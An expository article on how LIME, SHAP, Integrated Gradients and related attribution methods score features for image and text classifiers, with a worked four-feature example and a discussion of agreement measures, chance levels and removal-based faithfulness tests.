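# How far LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and related attribution methods agree on image and text classifiers

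## How LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and related methods score features

An attribution method scores each part of an input for its importance to one prediction of a trained model. If a network labels a photograph "lion", the method scores every patch of the photograph, and if a network labels a film review "positive", it scores every word. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are among the best known, and they often give different scores for the same prediction by the same model.

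People use the scores to check whether a model is right for the wrong reasons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the words LIME picked out included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism class. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed the problem. But this kind of check depends on the scores being accurate, and a second method might have ranked other words highest.

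### Classifiers, features and attributions

A classifier takes an input, returns a score for each class in a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest score. Attribution methods explain one class score at a time, usually that of the predicted class. Here $f(x)$ is that score for the input $x$. Ribeiro and colleagues take $f$ to be a probability, while the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the raw score before the network converts it into a probability.

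A feature is the unit that receives a score. In an image it can be a pixel, a square patch or a superpixel, which is an irregular region of similar colour. In a text it is a word or a token, which may be only part of a word. An attribution is a list of scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, one for each of the $d$ features. Most methods need a baseline, the value that stands for an absent feature, such as a black patch or a padding token. Masking means replacing chosen features with the baseline.

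Three types of model matter for the comparisons between methods:

- A residual network, or ResNet, is a convolutional network: it passes an image through many layers of small filters, each of which combines neighbouring values. Shortcuts add the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes very deep networks trainable.
- A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, adds one extra "class" token, and mixes the tokens by self-attention, a step that replaces each token with a weighted combination of all of them. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, contrast this global exchange with convolutional networks, which build up their picture from local neighbourhoods.
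- A BERT-type language model applies self-attention to the tokens of a text, after training on large amounts of text in which it had to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Developers turn it into a classifier by adding a final layer and training it further on labelled examples; DistilBERT and RoBERTa are models of this type.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the classifier around one input with a linear model and uses the coefficients as scores. It is a perturbation-based method, one that changes the input and watches the output, so it needs no access to the inside of the classifier. For an image it works like this:

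1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into $d$ superpixels.
2. LIME draws random masks. Each mask is a list $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ of ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a superpixel and 0 replaces it with the baseline.
3. The classifier scores each masked image, which gives a value $f(x_z)$ for each mask.
4. Each mask gets a weight $\pi(z)$, larger if the masked image is closer to the original.
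5. A weighted regression fits a linear function of the mask to the classifier's outputs.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Big(f(x_z) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_j\Big)^2 + \Omega(\beta),$$

where $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the linear model simple. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the score of superpixel $j$. For text the procedure is the same with words in place of superpixels, and a zero deletes the word. A recent study of scanned documents, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), still describes image LIME in this form.

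The software in common use departs from the original paper in several details. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out its defaults for images. A superpixel that is switched off takes its own mean colour, where Ribeiro and colleagues had greyed it out. The weight is

$$\pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{q})^2}{2\nu^2}\right),\qquad \nu = 0.25,$$

where $q$ is the share of superpixels still visible. A mask that hides half the image has a weight of about 0.50, and one that hides three quarters about 0.14. The software draws 1,000 masks and normally highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients. For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives the same width $\nu$ and 5,000 samples.

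LIME's image software also draws masks differently from the original paper. The paper's method first picks at random how many features to keep, so it produces both lightly and heavily masked inputs. The image software hides each superpixel with probability one half. With many superpixels, nearly every mask then hides about half of them, and *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) points out that almost no sample is close to the original image. If the classifier's output barely varies once half the image is hidden, the regression has almost nothing to fit.

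It also means that the proximity weights have little effect. Garreau and Mardaoui's photographs had about 60 superpixels each on average, and at that number the default weights raise the average share of visible superpixels from 50% to only about 51%. A fit that weights all masks equally therefore approximates LIME reasonably well on photographs, but not on inputs with only a few features.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

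SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides the payoff of a joint project among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the classifier's output as the payoff. Write $f(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

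$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the set $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering. So the formula describes a simple procedure: start from the baseline, switch the features on one at a time in random order, note how much the output changes when $i$ comes on, and average over all orders.

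Lundberg and Lee justify these scores with a uniqueness theorem. Among methods whose scores are the coefficients of a linear function of the mask, including LIME, only the Shapley values satisfy three properties. Local accuracy requires the scores and the baseline output to add up to $f(x)$. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to get a score of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same, regardless of which other features are present. However, the theorem assumes that $f(S)$ is already defined, and the output of a model with some features "absent" can be defined in several ways, which can lead to different scores.

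Computing the formula exactly takes one model output for every subset of features. For 60 superpixels that is $2^{60}$, more than a billion billion. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP gets around this with LIME's own regression. They drop the penalty $\Omega$ and replace the proximity weight with

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features the mask keeps. With this weight, a fit over all masks gives exactly the Shapley values, and a fit over a sample of masks estimates them. The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full mask, which forces the linear function to match the classifier exactly at the baseline and at the input. LIME has no such constraint.

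KernelSHAP and LIME weight masks quite differently. With four features, KernelSHAP gives masks that keep one, two and three features weights of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25, respectively. LIME's default weights for the same masks are about 0.14, 0.50 and 0.87.

Several other methods belong to the same group. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that if the regression weights all masks equally, the coefficients are the Banzhaf values, another division rule from game theory:

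$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

This is an unweighted average of the bracketed differences in the Shapley formula. Occlusion, or leave-one-out, uses only one of them, the drop in output when feature $i$ alone is removed from the complete input. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write all of these methods as weighted sums of the same $2^d$ masked predictions, so methods that share a baseline differ only in their weights.

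### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A gradient-based method uses the derivative of the output with respect to the input, which a neural network can supply in one backward pass. The simplest choice is the plain gradient,

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the class score changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw "saliency maps" of image classifiers. Many implementations take the absolute value. On photographs the sign can mislead, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one can have gradients of opposite sign.

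Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, this score is $w_i x_i$, exactly what feature $i$ adds to the output. A feature with value zero always scores zero, so if black has the value 0, the map for a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will give every pixel of the ball a score of zero.

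More seriously, both methods can give a score of zero to a feature that changed the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable. Let $f(x)$ equal $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stay at 1 from there on. Between the baseline $x = 0$ and the input $x = 2$, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only $x$ can have caused the rise. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient and the score are both zero. A trained network's output can flatten in the same way when its confidence is high.

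Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the whole way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from baseline to input. For a photograph and a black baseline, this is the photograph fading in from black. By the fundamental theorem of calculus the scores satisfy

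$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x'),$$

a property called completeness. It rules out the failure above, since a single changed feature has to receive the entire change in output.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the true value, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise users to check completeness and to add points if the scores do not add up. They suggest a black image as the baseline for image models and, for text, a zero vector in place of each token's embedding (the list of numbers the network takes as input for that token).

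Any other path from baseline to input would also give complete scores, but would divide the credit differently between features. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Methods that average over several paths can also do this. The Shapley value, for example, averages over all the paths that switch features on one at a time. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller value along the entire line. The Shapley value gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

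SmoothGrad deals with a different problem. Gradients of image networks can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, and maps of the plain gradient look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, average the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

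*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* recommends a noise level $\sigma$ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and reports little change beyond 50 noisy copies. Its evaluation was by eye, so it shows that SmoothGrad maps look cleaner, but not whether they describe the network better.

Four more methods appear often in comparisons:

- GradientSHAP averages the Integrated Gradients calculation over many baselines from the training data, at random points along each line.
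- DeepLIFT passes the difference between the output at the input and at a reference input back through the network layer by layer, with finite differences in place of derivatives. Its scores add up to the total difference, but two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores.
- Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, weights each by its average gradient, adds them and discards negative values. The result is a coarse map of regions, which users enlarge to the size of the image.
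- Attention rollout applies only to transformers: it averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, multiplies the results across layers, and reads off how much each patch or token feeds into the class token. No class score enters the calculation, so the map is the same for every class.

### A worked example with four features

A small function shows how these definitions can part ways even when every calculation is exact. Take

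$$f(x) = 12\,x_1x_2x_3^4 + 0.3\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 + 3.5\,x_4,$$

with baseline $(0,0,0,0)$ and input $(1,1,1,1)$. The output is 0 at the baseline and $12 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 3.5 = 15.9$ at the input.

**Shapley values.** The last three terms each involve one feature, which receives the term's full value (0.3, 0.1 and 3.5, respectively). The product term is zero until $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are all on, when it becomes 12. In a random ordering, each of the three has a one-in-three chance of being turned on last, so each receives $12/3 = 4$. The Shapley values are 4.3, 4.1, 4.0 and 3.5, which add up to 15.9.

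**Integrated Gradients.** At each point on the straight line, every feature has the same value $\alpha$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $12x_2x_3^4 + 0.3$, which becomes $12\alpha^5 + 0.3$ and integrates to $2 + 0.3 = 2.3$. The same steps give 2.1 for $x_2$. The derivative with respect to $x_3$ is $48x_1x_2x_3^3$, which becomes $48\alpha^5$ and integrates to 8.0. The derivative with respect to $x_4$ is always 3.5. The scores 2.3, 2.1, 8.0 and 3.5 again add up to 15.9. Software replaces the integral with a sum, which would give a total of about 17.8 with 20 points. By the completeness check, more points are needed, and 300 points give about 16.0.

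Suppose a LIME-style fit gives equal weight to all 16 masks of the four features. Each coefficient is then the average output over the eight masks that keep the feature, minus the average over the eight that hide it. The product term equals 12 in only two masks, those that keep $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ with or without $x_4$. It averages $24/8 = 3$ over the eight masks that keep $x_1$ and is always zero when $x_1$ is hidden. The product therefore adds 3 to the scores of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ and nothing to that of $x_4$. The scores are 3.3, 3.1, 3.0 and 3.5. They add up to 12.9 rather than 15.9 because the regression does not constrain their sum.

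| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Sum | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 15.9 | $x_1$ |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.3 | 2.1 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 15.9 | $x_3$ |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 12.9 | $x_4$ |
| Linear fit, LIME's default weights | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 3.8 | about 20 | $x_1$ |
| Occlusion | 12.3 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 3.5 | 39.9 | $x_1$ |
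| Gradient times input | 12.3 | 12.1 | 48.0 | 3.5 | 75.9 | $x_3$ |

Many studies keep only the highest-scoring quarter of the features. Here that is one feature, and it is different in each of the first three rows of the table.

The exponent on $x_3$ affects Integrated Gradients but not the methods that use masks. A mask sets $x_3$ to 0 or 1, and both numbers equal their own fourth power, so replacing $x_3^4$ with $x_3$ or $x_3^{100}$ would leave every masked output unchanged. Between 0 and 1, the output changes four times as much for a small relative change in $x_3$ as for the same relative change in $x_1$, so Integrated Gradients splits the 12 in the ratio 1 : 1 : 4. The plain gradient shows the same pattern more starkly because it measures the slope only at the input. It equals gradient times input here because every feature equals 1. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.1 gives nearly the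 same scores as the plain gradient, about 13.0, 12.8, 49.4 and 3.5.

The Shapley values and the equal-weight fit differ because of the product of three features. Shapley gives each feature in a product of $p$ features a share of $1/p$, while the equal-weight fit gives each a share of $1/2^{p-1}$, a result that Garreau and Mardaoui also derive for LIME on images when the proximity weights are nearly constant. The two shares are equal for a product of two features. For three, they are 1/3 and 1/4, which here gives scores of 4 and 3, and the score of 3.5 from the separate term $3.5x_4$ falls between them. For ten, they are 1/10 and 1/512. An equal-weight fit therefore gives low scores to features that have an effect only in large groups, and favours features like $x_4$ that have an effect of their own.

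The small terms $0.3x_1$ and $0.1x_2$ only break ties. Without them, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ would have identical Shapley values, and the choice of top feature would be arbitrary. Even with them, the largest Shapley value exceeds the next by only 0.2, out of a total of 15.9.

Real LIME weights the masks by proximity, which changes the result on four features. With the software's default weights, all 16 masks and no penalty, the scores are about 5.7, 5.5, 5.4 and 3.8, so $x_1$ comes first and LIME agrees with Shapley on the top feature. The weights are larger for masks that hide few features, and close to the full input, removing any one of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ removes the whole 12. A narrower proximity kernel would push the scores of these three features further towards their occlusion values. The score of $x_4$ also rises slightly above 3.5, because unequal weights make the presence of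 one feature depend on the others, and the regression adds part of the product's effect to the coefficient of $x_4$.

If $f$ had only its last three terms, every method in the table would return the same scores. This holds for linear models in general, provided the methods share a zero baseline. Garreau and Mardaoui tested how well this agreement holds for real networks. They summed Integrated Gradients within each superpixel and compared the top five superpixels with LIME's top five, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either. On small CIFAR-10 images, the index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On larger photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43 for three standard convolutional networks. An index of 0.35 means between two and three shared superpixels out of five, well above the 0.05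 that a random choice would give.

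## How agreement and faithfulness are measured when only the top quarter is kept

Garreau and Mardaoui used the Jaccard index to compare LIME with Integrated Gradients. It is one of several common measures of agreement, and two such measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of explanations. All of them compare one method's scores with another's, without using the model. Faithfulness measures test a method's scores against the model, usually by masking the features the method ranks highest and recording how much the model's output changes. A study needs both kinds of measure, because two methods can agree and still be wrong about the model.

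Many of these measures first binarise the scores, marking the highest-scoring features as selected and the rest as not selected. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, describe this as common practice. They divide each photograph into a 14 × 14 grid and keep the top quarter, 49 of the 196 patches.

### Rank correlation and top-k overlap

Spearman's rho compares two complete rankings. If there are no ties and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, then

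$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. Kendall's tau has the same range but counts pairs of features. If both methods put $C$ pairs in the same order and they put $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{d(d-1)/2}.$$

Instead of Kendall's $\tau$, some studies report pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order. Without ties it equals $(\tau+1)/2$, so unrelated rankings score 50%. *MCIR* (2026) reports tau-b, a version of $\tau$ corrected for ties, alongside a top-k measure.

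In the four-feature example, the Shapley values rank the features $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$, and Integrated Gradients ranks them $x_3, x_4, x_1, x_2$. Every feature moves by two places, so $\sum\delta_i^2 = 16$ and $\rho = -0.6$. Two of the six pairs keep their order and four reverse it, so $\tau = -0.33$.

People who use attributions at work seldom look at the whole ranking. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, who typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features. Of the 25, 21 called the set of top features the most critical piece of information, and 24 thought that the raw scores of different methods were not directly comparable. Krishna and colleagues therefore defined four measures on the top $k$ features, each as a fraction of $k$:

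- Feature agreement, or top-k overlap, counts the features that both methods select.
- Rank agreement counts only those that also have the same rank in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts only those to which both methods give the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same rank and the same sign.

At $k = 2$, the top features are $x_1$ and $x_2$ by Shapley value, and $x_4$ and $x_1$ by the equal-weight linear fit. The overlap is 50%, but rank agreement is zero because $x_1$ is first in one list and second in the other.

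For two selections $A$ and $B$ of equal size, the Jaccard index follows directly from the top-k overlap $s$:

$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} = \frac{s}{2-s}.$$

When two selections have equal size, an overlap of 50% corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.33, and an overlap of 80% to 0.67. The index then adds no information to the overlap, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge the agreement considerably. Comparing more than two methods at once requires another measure, such as the agreement@k of *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023).

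### What binarising discards

Keeping only the top quarter discards the ranking within it. If two methods pick the same 49 patches but rank them in exactly opposite orders, their overlap is still 100%.

The kept set also doesn't record how far apart the scores are. In the four-feature example, the top feature leads the next by 4.5 under Integrated Gradients but by only 0.2 under Shapley values, and this difference is lost when only the top feature is kept. Similarly, when the cutoff is 49 patches, the 49th-ranked patch is kept and the 50th is dropped, even if their scores are almost identical.

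There is a good argument for discarding the lower-ranked features. Rank correlation gives every pair of features the same weight, and most pairs consist of unimportant features. An image divided into 196 patches has 19,110 pairs. For any one method, both patches are outside the top quarter in 56% of these pairs, and both are inside it in only 6%. Kendall's tau therefore depends heavily on the order of patches that nobody would look at.

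*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) uses the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" to illustrate the problem with comparing explanations by rank. Two imaginary methods give "great" by far the highest score (1.00 and 0.80) and score the other six words between 0.01 and 0.06, in opposite orders. Kendall's tau, which uses only the ranks, is −0.43, although any reader would say that the explanations agree. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.99, and the paper recommends it for this reason.

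However, Pearson's correlation has the opposite weakness. The word "great" alone produces the 0.99, and across the other six words the correlation is exactly −1. Top-k overlap gives a sensible answer here only if $k$ is right. A quarter of seven words is 1.75, so $k$ has to be rounded. Rounding down keeps only "great" and gives an overlap of 100%, while rounding up adds a different second word for each method and lowers the overlap to 50%.

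Whether a strongly negative score counts as important depends on how features are ranked. Krishna and colleagues rank them by magnitude, so it does count. LIME's image software ranks by value, highlighting the largest positive coefficients. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) illustrate ranking by magnitude with the scores 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, where the second feature comes first. By value, the third feature comes first and the second comes last, so the top quarter, a single feature, is different under each ranking.

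The choice also affects tests of faithfulness. If those four scores described a linear model exactly, masking the second feature would raise the output by 0.9, and masking the third would lower it by 0.3. A test that rewards a drop in output would therefore penalise the ranking by magnitude, even though that ranking correctly selects the feature with the largest effect.

Rank correlation can lose signs in the same way. Schwarzschild and colleagues compute Spearman's rho on the ranks of the magnitudes, and show two explanations with identical magnitudes that have a rho of 1.00 but a Pearson correlation of −0.83. Methods that return absolute gradients have no signs to compare.

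### How much overlap chance produces

Take two selections of $k$ features out of $d$ that have nothing to do with each other. Each feature in the second selection has a probability of $k/d$ of also being in the first, so the expected number of shared features is

$$\mathbb{E}[m] = k\cdot\frac{k}{d} = \frac{k^2}{d}.$$

Two random selections, each containing a quarter of the features, share a quarter of their selected features on average. When each selection keeps 49 of 196 patches, the average overlap is 12.25 patches. The corresponding Jaccard index is $12.25/(98-12.25)$, or 1/7. The exact average is very slightly higher because the index is not a linear function of the number of shared patches.

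The number of shared features follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(m) = k\cdot\frac{k}{d}\cdot\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\cdot\frac{d-k}{d-1} = 49\cdot 0.25\cdot 0.75\cdot\frac{147}{195}\approx 6.93,$$

so the standard deviation is about 2.6 patches. On a single photograph, two unrelated selections will usually share between 7 and 17 patches, an overlap of roughly 14% to 35%. Over 1,000 photographs, the average is much steadier, with a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points. A mean overlap of 30% would then be far too high for chance, and would still be very little agreement.

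The other measures have quite different chance levels. Two random rankings have the same feature at a given rank with probability $1/d$, so chance rank agreement is about 0.5% for 196 patches, for any $k$.

| Measure | Level for two random rankings, 49 of 196 patches |
|---|---|
| Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 50% |
| Top-k overlap | 25% |
| Jaccard index | 0.14 |
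| Sign agreement, if signs are also random | 12.5% |
| Rank agreement | 0.5% |

A rank agreement of 10% is therefore twenty times the chance level, while a top-k overlap of 25% is no better than chance. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, who study models that classify DNA sequences, warn that people sometimes read agreement scores as though 0.5 were a natural midpoint. For any score $s$ with chance level $\pi$, they use the correction

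$$\frac{s-\pi}{1-\pi},$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. An overlap of 40% between two quarters becomes 0.20. Applied to top-k overlap, with $s = m/k$ and $\pi = k/d$, the correction gives

$$\frac{md-k^2}{k(d-k)}.$$

This is Kuncheva's index. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) lists it and the Jaccard index among the most widely accepted measures for comparing subsets of features.

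The 25% figure assumes that every patch is equally likely to be selected. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and two methods that both favoured the middle would overlap more than this by chance. If each picked 49 patches at random from the central 10 × 10 block, without using the model, their expected overlap would be 49%. Han and Kim met this problem with DNA, where protein binding sites cluster near the centre of the sequence. For one protein, taking position into account raised the chance level for recovering the known site from 3.9% to 7.0%. A fair chance level for photographs would also preserve each method's preference for certain positions, for example by comparing its selection on one photograph with another method's selection on a different one.

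The overlap expected by chance also changes with the threshold. *Overlapping Probabilities of Top Ranking Gene Lists* uses the same distribution to examine how the probability of a chance overlap depends on list length. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which compares explanations across models of similar accuracy, reports overlap for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features. Reporting several thresholds is sensible, but chance alone would raise the overlap from 5% to 25% over that range, so readers cannot tell from the raw figures whether the explanations agree better at one threshold than at another.

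Texts raise a further difficulty because their lengths vary, so a fixed $k$ selects a larger share of a short text than of a long one. Krishna and colleagues used $k = 11$ for news texts, a quarter of the average length, which implies an average of about 44 words. The overlap expected by chance is 25% for a text of 44 words, 50% for one of 22 and 12.5% for one of 88. In a text of 15 words, any two selections of 11 share at least seven words, and in a text of 11 words or fewer, any two methods overlap by 100%.

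These errors do not cancel out. In a collection with equal numbers of 22-word and 66-word texts, the average length is again 44, but the average chance overlap is 33%. Keeping a quarter of each text's words avoids the problem, apart from rounding.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026), a credit-risk study, found that SHAP and LIME shared 8 of their top 10 features but ranked those eight quite differently, with a Kendall's tau of 0.43. The data are tabular and have only 17 features, so two random lists of ten would share 5.9 on average.

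### Removal and retention tests

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defines the two standard tests of faithfulness for a selection. In the notation of the Shapley formula,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(S) = f(N) - f(N\setminus S), \qquad \text{sufficiency}(S) = f(N) - f(S).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the selected features are removed, and higher values are better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected features are kept, and lower values are better. Either can be negative if masking makes the model more confident.

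If both tests use the same baseline, keeping $S$ is the same as removing everything else, so the sufficiency of the top quarter is also the comprehensiveness of the bottom three quarters. When $S$ is the top quarter, comprehensiveness is measured with three quarters of the input visible and sufficiency with only one quarter. A model that wasn't trained on inputs masked this heavily may respond to the masking itself. Jin and colleagues' stability rate also starts from the heavily masked input, but measures how often the predicted class stays the same when some hidden features are restored.

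Deletion and insertion curves repeat these tests at every threshold. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) remove pixels in order of importance and plot the probability of the predicted class against the share removed. A faithful ranking should make the deletion curve fall quickly, so a smaller area under it is better. The insertion curve starts from an image with all pixels removed and adds them back in the same order, so a larger area is better. Comprehensiveness at a quarter is how far the deletion curve has fallen once a quarter of the features are gone. Sufficiency at a quarter is how far the insertion curve is below its final value once a quarter of the features are back, again provided the baseline is the same.

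In practice, deletion and insertion tests often mask images differently. Petsiuk and colleagues fill deleted regions with a constant colour but start insertion from a blurred image. A classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings, so blurring would hardly test deletion. Inserting pixels onto a plain canvas can create misleading shapes, such as an oval region that might look like a balloon. Both choices are reasonable, but the areas under the deletion and insertion curves then measure responses to different kinds of masking.

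*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharply concentrated maps do better on deletion curves and more spread-out maps do better on insertion curves. It prefers deletion because deletion tests the model near the real image, whereas insertion from a black image starts far from the real one. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), some studies still set a threshold for these curves by stopping after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels.

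A deletion curve may not fall. Han and Kim masked sequences of 512 DNA letters in the order given by Integrated Gradients. For one protein, the model's average output started at 0.676, fell to 0.555 after 32 letters, and then rose to a peak of 0.767 after 128 letters. That is exactly a quarter of the sequence, so comprehensiveness at a quarter would be −0.09. The model's output for a fully masked sequence was 0.596, above the threshold for a positive prediction, so the mask seemed to act as evidence for the positive class. Han and Kim recommend running the model on a fully masked input before using a deletion curve, which takes a single prediction. For another of their five proteins, that prediction was 0.032, and the curve was usable.

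Faithfulness scores, like agreement scores, need a chance level for comparison, but it can't be calculated from a formula because it depends on the model. ERASER estimates it by giving the words random scores. On its multiple-choice questions about common sense, keeping the words with the highest gradient scores gave a sufficiency of 0.226, compared with 0.224 for random words. The gradient scores were therefore no better than random at finding words that support the answer on their own. They did beat random scores on comprehensiveness, 0.124 to 0.072.

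These ERASER figures are averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. The benchmark also offers a single threshold for each dataset, the average number of words that human annotators marked as evidence. That threshold is easy to interpret, but there is no particular reason why the model should use as many words as people do.

Two tests that Sarpong and Commey describe each avoid part of the problem. Infidelity uses the scores without binarising them. It applies many random perturbations to the input, compares the change in output predicted from the scores with the actual change, and averages the squared errors. ROAR (remove and retrain) still needs a threshold, but it trains a new model on the masked data, so masked inputs are no longer unfamiliar. If the ranking is faithful, masking the top-ranked features should reduce the new model's accuracy more than random masking does.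 ROAR requires a full training run for every threshold, and its result describes the new model rather than the one being explained.

### The four-feature example at a quarter and at a half

The function from the worked example, $f(x) = 12\,x_1x_2x_3^4 + 0.3\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 + 3.5\,x_4$, shows how much the threshold can matter. It has four features, so keeping the top quarter leaves one. SHAP ranks $x_1$ highest, and masking it lowers the output from 15.9 to 3.6, a drop of 12.3. Integrated Gradients ranks $x_3$ highest, and masking it lowers the output by 12.0. LIME ranks $x_4$ highest, and masking it lowers the output by only 3.5.

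LIME here means the equal-weight fit. With the software's default weights, its results would be the same as SHAP's.

| Test | Features selected | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | LIME (equal weights) | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | a quarter | 12.3 | 12.0 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | a half | 12.4 | 15.5 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | a quarter | 15.6 | 15.9 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
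| Sufficiency (lower is better) | a half | 15.5 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 14.0 |
| Area under deletion curve (lower is better) | all thresholds | 4.6 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Area under insertion curve (higher is better) | all thresholds | 5.3 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

LIME has the lowest comprehensiveness when the top quarter of features is masked, well below a random choice, and the highest when the top half is masked, although its attribution scores are the same in both cases. At a half, LIME adds $x_1$ to $x_4$, and masking both features removes the product and the separate term $3.5x_4$. SHAP adds $x_2$ to $x_1$. Masking $x_1$ already removes the whole product, so masking $x_2$ as well lowers the output by only another 0.1. SHAP's comprehensiveness therefore falls below the random average at a half, even though the Shapley values are exact.

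Sufficiency at a quarter favours LIME, unlike comprehensiveness at the same threshold, because no single feature can preserve any of the product and only $x_4$ contributes much by itself. At three quarters, sufficiency favours SHAP, which keeps all three features of the product and scores 3.5, against about 12 for each of the other two methods.

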